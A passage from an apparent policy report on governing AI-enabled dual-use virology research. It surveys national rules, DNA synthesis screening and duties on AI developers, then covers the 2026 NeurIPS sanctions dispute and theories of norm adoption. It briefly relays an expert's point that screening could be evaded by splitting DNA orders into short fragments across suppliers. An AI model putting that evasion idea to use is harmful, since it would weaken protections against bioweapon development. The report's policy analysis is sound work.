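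In their *Nature* article *Dual-Use Virology Research in the Age of AI* (2026), Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey argue that policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC) should take account of recent technology, including AI. They also defend the benefits of genetically modifying viruses, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*. The American policy partly takes account of AI, since an AI-designed virus gets the same scrutiny as any other once someone applies for funding to make it, but it does little about the release of the AI model used to design the virus.

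A conditional rule could close that gap without requiring review of everything. According to the National Academies, a participant at the 2025 workshop suggested that if a model can design a new pathogen with high accuracy, experts should review it before publication. Most protein models would never meet that condition. But someone would have to decide what counts as high accuracy, and proving a model's accuracy might require the laboratory work that the rule was meant to prevent.

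China's 2023 rules on ethics review come closer to covering computational work. Institutions doing ethically sensitive research in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee. Seven kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts. These include creating new synthetic species with major effects on people or the environment, and developing AI systems that can mobilise public opinion. A model that predicts viral mutations does not clearly match any of the seven, so the institution's own committee would probably make the final decision.

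European export law can cover information as well as materials. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send his revised H5N1 paper to *Science* in the United States. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence. The requirement gave the government some control over the manuscript before any editor had accepted it. Export law exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, so whether it covers a new biological AI model would depend on how officials interpret those exemptions.

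### Orders for synthetic DNA

Most ways of turning a computer design into an organism need synthetic DNA. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works for a supplier, calls voluntary screening useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer.

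The first American attempt to change this was a framework from April 2024, which required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers were to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Stricter standards due on 13 October 2026 would require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions even if they resembled nothing on a government list. These standards could catch AI-redesigned proteins like those in the *Science* study. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to meet them had still not appeared eleven days before the deadline.

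By then the framework's future was itself in doubt, because the May 2025 order had told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It works as follows:

1. Anyone who receives federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA or RNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from a certified supplier.
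2. The supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify the customer and keep records for at least eight years.
3. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, tests the screening software and tries to trick the suppliers.
4. Operators of the screening software report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.
5. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.

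The new US rules on synthetic DNA take effect in stages over 340 days. The 2024 framework already set conditions for federal money, so *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report in *Science*, oversimplifies when it describes the earlier system as voluntary. The larger change is that NIST will check what suppliers could previously assert about themselves. Drew Endy, an organiser of the 2025 Asilomar meeting, called that real progress.

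Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but pointed out that a determined person could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. This takes skill, so the threshold will deter a beginner more than a trained molecular biologist. Gronvall noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter an organism without ordering a whole new sequence. Endy doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much in so little time.

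The largest gap is again private funding. A supplier that sells only to companies and private laboratories has little reason to join the system, though one that also sells to publicly funded laboratories may find it easier to screen every customer. NTI wants Congress to extend the duty to all suppliers and says that major American synthesis companies support such legislation. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a letter asking for mandatory screening, which would place new duties on the DNA industry but not on AI companies.

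The European Commission has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group for AI regulation. The proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text, and they can weaken it. If it passes with a duty on every supplier in the EU market, it will be broader than the American policy. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. China's Biosecurity Law instead requires buyers to register any equipment or biological agents that are on a control list, so that officials can trace them. Individuals may not buy or hold the listed items. How much this restricts DNA orders depends on what officials put on the list.

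Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists New Zealand, Britain and the EU among the places working on screening. She argues that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. A Shanghai supplier that sells to federally funded American laboratories would have a commercial reason to get certified, whatever Chinese law required, but a supplier with only Chinese customers would not. The American policy also does not require a certified company to treat its other customers the same way.

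Screening by DNA suppliers seems to be well short of complete. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that nobody should be able to work out easily which suppliers would let a bad order through. If a journal asked authors where they bought their DNA, the editor could use the answer, but publishing it beside every paper might help someone find the careless suppliers. The journal could avoid the problem by keeping the supplier's name confidential and printing only that the supplier screens.

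### Duties on AI developers

Governments have mostly written their AI rules for general-purpose and frontier models, not for biology in particular, according to Hindustan Times. The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of the laws compared here. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and the EU's code of practice for these developers lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to examine. California requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including models giving expert-level help with making a biological weapon.

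Both laws use computing power to decide which models are large enough. The EU presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Engineers often estimate the training total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of letters or words in the training data, and then by six. For the largest version of Evo 2, that gives:

6 × 40 billion weights × 9.3 trillion letters ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

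Evo 2's estimated training compute is less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about a fiftieth of California's. The estimate is rough because Evo 2's design differs from that of a standard chatbot, but an error of a few per cent would not put it above either threshold. Evo 2 is also not general-purpose in the ordinary sense, and the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Evo 2, one of the best-known models in biology, therefore probably avoids the main duties in both the EU and California.

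The United States briefly had a rule that would have applied to the biological model Evo 2. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report their safety tests to the government if they used more than 10²³ calculations to train a model mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 used about 22 times that many. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's release. Setting a lower threshold for biological models was sensible because they can be dangerous at sizes too small for a good chatbot, though the rule would also have covered large models trained without pathogen data.

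China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and make biological weapons. It advises developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training, much as Evo 2's developers left out human viruses. The framework is not legally binding, but a journal that asked authors how they had filtered their training data could cite it alongside American practice.

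In autumn 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, and Google DeepMind is expected to give the lab access to its models. According to Hindustan Times, the lab aims to speed up medical research and to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab adds money and expertise but creates no legal duties. It would depend on cooperation from the companies that help fund it, just as Britain's existing AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test models before release. The lab could help journals and conferences most by publishing tests for biological models that any developer could run.

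### How many countries have rules

Writers on biosecurity sometimes say that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC). Sharma and colleagues make this claim in their study of bioRxiv, citing publications from 2004, 2022 and 2023. Sharma and colleagues do not list the countries or explain what they counted as formal oversight. The 2004 publication, a report by an American committee, appeared before the United States had its own DURC policy, so it cannot be the source of a current total. Without a list, nobody can check whether the figure includes Canada, whose licensing law covers dual use without a separate DURC policy, or whether it counts the EU as one system or 27.

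The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which used a different method to score 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics, reported a much smaller number. It found that fewer than 5% of them, or nine at most, provided oversight of dual-use research. Some countries may have added rules since then, but a stricter definition could explain the difference just as well. By either count, most countries have no dedicated system. Neither figure is precise enough to show whether the number is growing, and a country without a DURC policy may still control pathogens through safety or weapons law.

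### Rules on paper and rules in use

The clearest evidence of enforcement in the United States is that agencies suspended funding for 40 research projects in 2025 under the executive order. 虎嗅网 reports that these will remain suspended under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some involve antibodies with no direct link to altering a pathogen. The suspensions show that the government can act quickly against its own grantees, but not that it chose the most dangerous projects, and they provide no evidence about privately funded laboratories.

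The system for detecting violations of the new policy was still incomplete in November 2026. The independent review body was due by 18 October, the lists of entities of concern by 17 November, and the committees at each institution by 16 January 2027. Once it exists, the review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects raise no concern. The US government has also tied compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Whistleblowers can sue under it and share in any money recovered, so a laboratory technician could have a financial reason to report a false statement. The new DNA policy uses the same law, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

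Strong penalties could also discourage honesty. Researchers who report an unexpected result have to stop the project, and they may lose federal money for years if they fail to recognise one. Most will probably report, but some may avoid experiments that could surprise them or describe their results more vaguely. Editors would have trouble detecting either, because they would see only the finished paper.

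In China, the best-documented punishments concern gene editing, including He Jiankui's prison sentence and the dismissal of two scientists in 2026. These cases are good evidence that Chinese authorities will punish researchers after a scandal, but they are little help in judging how officials apply the rules on dual-use pathogens, where a violation might never become public. European enforcement on AI is too new to judge, since the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. In Britain, the Council on Strategic Risks, an American research institute, welcomed the government's 2023 biosecurity strategy but said it needed "sustained attention on implementation" (summary in Homeland Security Newswire).

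### What an editor can presume about home review

Suppose *Science* receives four papers on models that predict how a respiratory virus escapes antibodies. They come from a federally funded American university, an American company with no public money, a Chinese university and a Canadian institute. None of the teams has built a virus. The editor should not assume that a government-backed reviewer has assessed the misuse risk of any of these models. The American university had to consider whether federal policy covered the project, but could properly conclude that computational work was exempt. The company had no such duty. An ethics committee at the Chinese university may have looked at the project, and the Canadian institute's licence concerns the pathogens it stores.

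If all four groups had made and tested the predicted variants, the editor could assume more about earlier review. The Canadian laboratory would need a licence, and the Chinese one would probably need approval or registration. If the work started after the new system was running, the American university would have to show that it was not prohibited. The company might still have had no outside review. Even reviewers who had approved a project might have considered only whether the virus could escape from the building, not whether the method should be published.

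Under American policy, journals can learn which submissions involve covered research by telling authors to identify it in their cover letters. Federally funded researchers must then describe their precautions, any limits on information that came with their funding, and the status of the institutional review. This duty applies only if the journal asks. The policy also suggests that journals consider special review procedures for such papers, and a researcher's risk plan can include warning a publisher before submission.

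A journal could ask all authors a similar question. They would name the body that reviewed their work, give the date of the review, and say whether it covered the release of data and models as well as laboratory safety. "No such body exists here" would have to be an acceptable answer, because a scientist in a country without a DURC system has broken no rule. NeurIPS made a comparable allowance for research on people.

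The editor would then need to arrange a review for authors whose countries didn't provide one. Otherwise the journal would either publish their work with less scrutiny than other papers or reject it because of where they live. Arranging these reviews would add to the work of a small pool of expert reviewers, and authors from poorer countries could wait longer for a decision. A panel shared by several journals would reduce this burden, but it would still have to decide how far to trust a certificate from an unfamiliar committee, written in a language none of the panel's members could read.

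## What happens when a dispute between states reaches a conference?

In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that US government sanctions prevented it from considering papers from some institutions. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and the conference apologised within the week. The dispute had nothing to do with biology, but every venue's rules on biology depend on scientists in rival countries wanting to publish in the same places, and the dispute put that at risk.

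### The dispute day by day

On Monday 23 March, NeurIPS published the handbook for its 2026 conference. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis on a technology blog, reproduces the handbook's original sanctions clause. According to the clause, the conference could not accept papers from people representing sanctioned institutions because US law prohibited the NeurIPS Foundation from providing them with "services", including peer review, editing and publishing. The clause linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions.

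聯合新聞網's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, a Taiwanese news report that relays the Chinese business magazine Caixin, says NeurIPS used to apply sanctions case by case, after accepting a paper and before publishing it. Now the conference could exclude an author before anyone had read the paper.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, responded on Wednesday 25 March. In a statement quoted in Guangming Daily's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026), it said that barring particular institutions politicised academic exchange. It called on all Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or provide it with any academic services, which would include reviewing. CCF said that if the conference did not correct the rule promptly, it would remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals, which Chinese universities use when deciding promotions.

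Other bodies joined in on Thursday. The Chinese Association of Automation made the same appeal. It also said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list without waiting for a correction, according to HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊*. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which oversees the country's national scientific societies, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

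Individual researchers also withdrew, and not all of them worked for Chinese institutions. A summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, who declined senior roles at the conference. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign declined to review for the first time since 2020. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore also refused to referee, although she had no tie to a listed institution and was not a citizen of a sanctioned country.

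On Friday 27 March, CAST followed its criticism with two measures, set out in its *Statement* (2026). It would stop taking applications to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026 and would spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on foreign ones that respected the rights of Chinese scholars. In applications for CAST projects, it would also stop accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements", the works that applicants select as evidence of their ability. A paper could still earn some credit if the relevant Chinese society evaluated it.

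NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards, according to Baptista, who covered the dispute for Reuters. In a statement still posted on *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), NeurIPS says the handbook had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the conference has to follow. It blames a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, denies that it intended to go beyond what the law requires, and says it has replaced the link and clarified the text.

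### The broad list and the narrow one

The OFAC search tool covers several lists with very different legal effects, so a researcher who searches for an employer's name could get a match for a reason unrelated to publishing. The US Commerce Department keeps a separate list, which caused a similar dispute in 2019 and is often confused with OFAC's lists.

| List | Legal effect | Position at NeurIPS after the correction |
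|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, kept by OFAC | Freezes assets and bars people and organisations in the US from dealing with those listed, including by providing services | Papers refused |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list, also kept by OFAC | Stops US investors from trading the listed companies' shares and other securities | Papers considered |
| Entity List, kept by the Commerce Department | Restricts exports of US technology to those listed | Not mentioned in the eligibility rule |

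The telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the second list. The original clause would have barred their researchers from submitting papers because of a rule about buying shares. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* calls this the most critical technical error in the affair. NeurIPS had just described the policy as a legal requirement, but it could remove this part because the law had never required it.

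Journalists had trouble with the lists too. The summary attached to Caixin's article puts Huawei on the SDN List, while a later Taiwanese report says the dispute was about the Entity List. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes the corrected wording as if it were the original. Readers could easily have concluded that NeurIPS had apologised for the narrower ban, which it in fact kept.

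That narrower ban still affects many institutions. Tang reports that about 873 Chinese entities are on the SDN List. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page bars papers from all of them and from anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" one. The page does not define affiliation, so a professor with a part-time post at a listed company cannot tell from it whether to submit. Although it was written to clear up a legal misunderstanding, the page also places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

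A student's account in Caixin's report suggests how such uncertainty spreads. He had interned at a Chinese institution that the United States later sanctioned, and said he then met "soft" restrictions when he looked for work in America. This is one anonymous account, but it fits how employers and committees tend to behave when a mistake could hurt them and nobody will penalise them for excessive caution.

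### Whether peer review is a service

The policy depends on treating peer review as a service that sanctions law can prohibit. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reports that no court has decided whether it is one. US law exempts "informational materials" from this kind of sanction, which protects a finished paper, but reviewers and editors help shape a paper before it is finished. In a 2024 legal settlement, OFAC accepted that organisers could let sanctioned people speak at public conferences under narrow conditions, but speaking at a conference involves less help from the organisers than months of review and revision.

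The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes journals and runs conferences, had faced the question twice before. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from countries under US trade embargoes. The reversal allowed IEEE's journals to continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

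In the second case, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers. CCF reacted much as it would in 2026. The restriction ended after the Commerce Department clarified that its export rules, which contain an exception for fundamental research, did not treat peer review as a controlled service.

In both disputes an American organisation had read the law more broadly than it needed to, and Chinese computer scientists objected through the same society. NeurIPS restricted who could submit papers, which does more damage to a young researcher's career than IEEE's restriction on who could review them. In 2019 the department that wrote the rules clarified them, but in 2026 OFAC had not done so when the blog's analysis appeared. The NeurIPS correction therefore rests on the foundation's own opinion of its duties, an opinion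 that new lawyers or stricter enforcement could change.

Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have said whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. Other researchers suggested moving the NeurIPS foundation out of the United States. The main site for the 2026 meeting was already Sydney, but the foundation is registered in California and has to follow US sanctions wherever its members gather, so moving only the meeting would not help.

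### Why the conference changed course so quickly

NeurIPS depends heavily on researchers in China. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* estimates that institutions in mainland China produce 12% to 15% of its accepted papers. It also cites a March 2026 analysis by The Economist of a sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers, about half of which involved someone with a Chinese academic background, wherever they now worked. Neither figure counts papers that researchers in China and the United States wrote together, which would better measure how closely the two communities cooperate.

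Losing reviewers was probably a more urgent threat than losing submissions. The 2025 conference used more than 20,000 reviewers and more than 1,600 area chairs. If submissions fall, the organisers can accept a larger share of them or run a smaller meeting, but if reviewers leave after the papers have come in, the remaining volunteers have to read more papers each and everyone's reviews get worse. NeurIPS doesn't publish reviewers' nationalities, so outsiders can't tell how many would have left.

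Chinese institutions had much less say in how the foundation was run. Its public list of board members in 2025 included nobody from a mainland Chinese institution. Researchers who might have noticed the mistake before publication were therefore not on the board, and a boycott was one of the few ways they could influence the decision afterwards.

Still, the timing doesn't prove that the boycott caused the reversal. Researchers outside China also complained, and NeurIPS says it was correcting an error. An organisation that finds it has gone further than the law requires has good reason to reverse its decision even without pressure, and NeurIPS lost nothing by doing so. The boycott probably made it act within days instead of weeks. A demand to accept papers from institutions on the SDN List would have been a much harder test, because the foundation would have had to risk breaking the law.

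### What happened afterwards

CAST kept its measures after the apology but described them in milder terms. According to 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, it restated them as follows:

- CAST would not fund travel to NeurIPS 2026, but scholars could go with other money.
- Submitting and publishing papers was a scholar's legitimate right. CAST would not interfere with it or attach any political or moral meaning to it.
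- For CAST's own projects, earlier NeurIPS papers would count as before. The author of a 2026 paper could ask the relevant national society to assess it, and CAST would follow the society's conclusion.
- CAST would decide later how to treat papers from 2027 onwards.
- Other institutions, and the national societies themselves, could make their own decisions.

This was much narrower than a boycott. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* says that CAST's recognition directly affects tenure, grants and university rankings, but CAST's texts cover only its own projects and expressly leave everyone else free. A researcher at a Chinese university who never applied to CAST might have noticed no difference unless the university copied the policy. Even so, the restatement left a penalty in place after NeurIPS had removed the rule that provoked it.

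It is less clear what CCF did. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University page, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, lists NeurIPS among CCF's top-ranked conferences, along with the May 2026 paper submission deadlines. But the page is undated and is not CCF's own catalogue, so it is only weak evidence that CCF did not carry out its threat. It also doesn't show whether CCF withdrew its call for a boycott.

Authors had until 4 May to register an abstract and until 6 May to submit the paper, more than five weeks after the apology. Without public figures on how many papers came from China that year or how many NeurIPS accepted, we can't tell whether the boycott call kept authors away. A comparison would also need to account for overall growth in submissions, since China's share could fall even if its total rose.

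Contact appears to have continued. NeurIPS scheduled its meeting for 6 to 12 December in Sydney, with satellite meetings in Paris and Atlanta from 9 to 13 December. Its organising committee includes Yisen Wang of Peking University as a tutorial chair, and its 13 invited speakers include Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, describes him as the first person to give an invited talk in the main programme while employed at a mainland Chinese university or research institute. The invitation shows that neither he nor the organisers regarded the relationship as over, but an invitation to one eminent scientist is little evidence of the choices of thousands of students.

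The best evidence on how Chinese authors respond to official disapproval comes from another conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which CCF had downgraded from A to B in a change unrelated to sanctions. Chinese authors still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting, over 60% of the total. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report published by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of CCF's grades.

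The number is large, but the article gives no Chinese total for the previous year, so the downgrade may still have reduced submissions. A B-grade conference also remains on CCF's list, and papers published there still earn their authors some credit. Removal from the list, which CCF threatened for NeurIPS, could have a much larger effect.

Travel was the greater obstacle at IJCAI. China had 669 registrations, the most of any country, but the reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls in Bremen. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, blamed strict visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou for much of the gap. Roudi, who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because US visas take so long to obtain. Authors who cannot travel can still publish and must still follow the written rules, but they miss the workshops and corridor conversations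 where people argue about what the rules should be.

### Limits that reach biology directly

The corrected NeurIPS rule does not mention biology, and the group with the virus model could submit from any university that is not on the SDN List or affiliated with someone who is. The group's funding is more likely to cause trouble, because the American exemption for computational research does not cover projects that involve a country of concern, and the 2025 order labels China as one.

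Suppose the group is based in Boston and wants to work with virologists in Beijing who have better data on a strain circulating in Asia. A conference would be free to publish their joint paper, but the Boston team might be unable to use federal money for the work. The team could drop its partners, find private funding, or choose another subject. It would make that decision before any reviewer saw a manuscript, and NeurIPS couldn't correct it by changing a link.

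Losing joint projects also affects norms. Researchers who share a project have to agree on what data to leave out of training, who may download the model and what the paper will say about misuse. They learn each other's habits, and each team can see whether the other keeps to the agreement. Two teams that work separately may accept the same conference rule but interpret it differently, and nobody would be in a position to notice.

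Sanctions could also interfere with managed access, because someone has to check each applicant, sign an agreement and perhaps run the software for them. Those steps resemble a service more than publishing a paper does, so an American host would have more reason to worry about sanctions when accepting an applicant from a listed institution. No ruling establishes this, and most Chinese universities should not be affected. But a cautious host could repeat NeurIPS's mistake and refuse everyone whose employer appeared in the search tool.

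The arrangement for the *Science* study of DNA screening is partly protected from this problem because IBBIS, which handles requests, is meant to be based in Geneva. A model kept on a university's servers in California would not have that protection. A venue that requires authors to offer managed access could therefore ask them which scientists the law will bar from applying, and whether a host in another country could serve them instead.

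### What a boycott does to a norm

In March 2026, Chinese scientific societies penalized the NeurIPS conference in the way scientists usually penalize each other. They believed it had broken a norm of openness, so they told their members not to submit papers or review for it, and CAST withdrew funding and recognition. The conference quickly issued a statement of regret.

CAST's decision about recognition matters most for biosecurity rules. Suppose the virus-model group works in Shanghai and would rather not limit who can download its weights. As long as a NeurIPS paper helps its members win grants and promotions, they have a reason to accept the limits. If every funder and university they depended on stopped counting NeurIPS papers, they could publish at a domestic conference and lose very little, and the NeurIPS Code of Ethics would no longer affect what they did.

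CAST took only a small step in that direction, since it did not restrict other funders and it let authors apply for recognition. The domestic conference might also have stricter rules on biology than NeurIPS, whose reviewers have no category for it. But Chinese organisers would choose the safeguards for Chinese authors without having to agree on them with anyone else, and the two communities could end up with separate rules.

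The call to refuse all academic services would also cover the volunteers who do ethics reviews. If they withdrew, people from fewer countries would judge whether a pathogen model was too dangerous to release, and a Chinese author who received an unwelcome decision would have better grounds for calling it a foreign judgment. The conference has few reviewers who know any biology, and it would lose some of them.

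The affair may have made authors more suspicious of rules that organisers present as unavoidable. NeurIPS told researchers that the law left it no choice, then admitted four days later that the law required much less. If the conference next says that a certain kind of protein model must stay behind access controls, some Chinese researchers may reasonably ask whether the reason is safety or American policy. Organisers can address that doubt more easily if they base the rule on a model's capabilities or training data, which reviewers can examine, and apply it equally to authors in the United States and China.

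A more hopeful interpretation is that both sides settled quickly because they value a shared venue and did not want a permanent break. NeurIPS apologised rather than spend weeks consulting lawyers while Chinese authors made other plans. CCF could have removed the conference from its catalogue at once, but made removal conditional on NeurIPS refusing to change. After the apology, CAST told scholars that they were free to submit and left the question of 2027 open.

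Others in China were less attached to the arrangement. On 28 March a commentary on People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, said that the countermeasures might help China build its own conferences and journals faster, and that a mature scientific power should help make the rules. China can build those venues while its scientists continue to publish at NeurIPS, and as the venues improve, scientists will lose less by joining a future boycott. CAST's decision on how to count papers from 2027 will be an early sign of whether it still wants its scientists to need NeurIPS.

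## Can a norm hold when some countries do not adopt it?

A norm can survive without universal support, but how much it achieves then depends on what it requires. An agreement to keep a dangerous result secret fails if even one group publishes it. Routine precautions help even when some laboratories don't take them, because each laboratory that does reduces the danger a little.

### How norms spread between countries

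In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a norm. First, campaigners they call "norm entrepreneurs" persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who helped found what is now the International Committee of the Red Cross after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. If enough governments join, the norm reaches a tipping point. Other governments then adopt it quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. Professional training contributes to this because it teaches people what to value as well as how to do a job.

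Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from cases like women's suffrage and the ban on anti-personnel land mines that a norm rarely starts to spread quickly before a third of states have adopted it. Twenty states accepted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, about a third of the states that then existed, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. The land mine ban spread faster. It had the support of 60 states, again about a third, by May 1997, and 124 had accepted the treaty by that December.

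The one-third figure is a rough observation. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars have not explained why norms tip or found a way to predict when one will, and most of their examples are norms that succeeded. A third of today's states would be about 65. Just under 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research, and even that count is uncertain. The academies' 2005 biosecurity statement had 68 supporters, but no cascade followed, which suggests that endorsing a norm does less to spread it than adopting it.

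It also matters which states join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support in 1997 for the treaty banning them mattered more than support from a country that had never made or used any. The ban spread even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

A ban on land mines helps even if some countries don't join, because each country that gives them up leaves fewer mines in the ground. Keeping the instructions for a dangerous experiment secret requires the cooperation of every country capable of producing them, since any one of them could release the instructions to everyone. A secrecy norm adopted by a third of the world's states would therefore offer little reassurance.

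Finnemore and Sikkink also collect hypotheses about which norms spread across countries. Clear, specific rules seem to spread more easily than vague ones. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people also seem to spread well, especially when few steps separate the act from the injury. It seems to help, too, if a new norm resembles an older one. Campaigners against chemical weapons, for example, could draw on an existing prohibition of poison.

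A norm of restraint in AI-biology is easier to promote because it resembles one that most governments already accept, the renunciation of biological weapons. The number of steps between releasing a model and harming someone makes it harder to promote. A released model would hurt someone only if another person used it to design a pathogen, built the pathogen and spread it. Biosecurity campaigners therefore have nothing comparable to the photographs of injured people that campaigners against land mines could show. *Governing the AI-biotech Convergence* (2026), an article in *EMBO Reports*, identifies another obstacle in cultural values, which often determine what uses of biotechnology people accept.

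### The unilateralist's curse

When each of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each relies on their own judgement of the common good, the step will be taken too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces this problem with an imaginary case. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

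The cause is ordinary error. Some people overestimate the value of publishing and others underestimate it. The average of their estimates may be accurate, but one person is enough to publish, so the highest estimate determines what happens, and it tends to rise as the group grows. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that all the other bidders think the winner has paid too much.

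Bostrom and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let V be the true value of publishing, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Each of N people sees V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V is negative, a person wrongly judges publication worthwhile if the error is larger than −V, which has probability:

p = 1 − F(−V)

If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one person publishes is:

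P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. Each person has about a 16% chance of misjudging the case. The chance that somebody publishes is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards publishing.

The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. One way to apply it is to ask how valuable publishing would be if everyone else had looked at the evidence and decided against it. In a version of the model where publishing is as likely to be good as bad, a person deciding alone would publish if their estimate of its value was above zero. With two people, each should publish only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with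 four, only if it exceeds 1.

Scientists could also discuss the decision with each other, but this works badly in the hardest cases. They may not know who else has made the same discovery, and telling others about it may be the step in dispute. A confidential panel at a journal would be a practical compromise because it takes the decision away from the most optimistic author, but it would have no control over scientists who publish elsewhere.

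A principle of conformity that stops reckless people will sometimes also stop a dissenter who is right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. Their clearest example of harm is a landowner's introduction of wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. They are less sure that *The Progressive* did harm when it worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which the magazine did because its staff believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than openness.

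The same mathematics applies when any single member can block a group from taking a good step. The consensus rule of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gives every member this power, so one overly pessimistic government can block one. Requiring every country to agree before a norm takes effect therefore creates another version of the problem the requirement was meant to solve.

### Secrecy, safeguards and delay

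The examples below show how uneven adoption affects different kinds of norm. They assume that ten groups decide independently, and they use invented numbers, so they are not estimates of any real risk.

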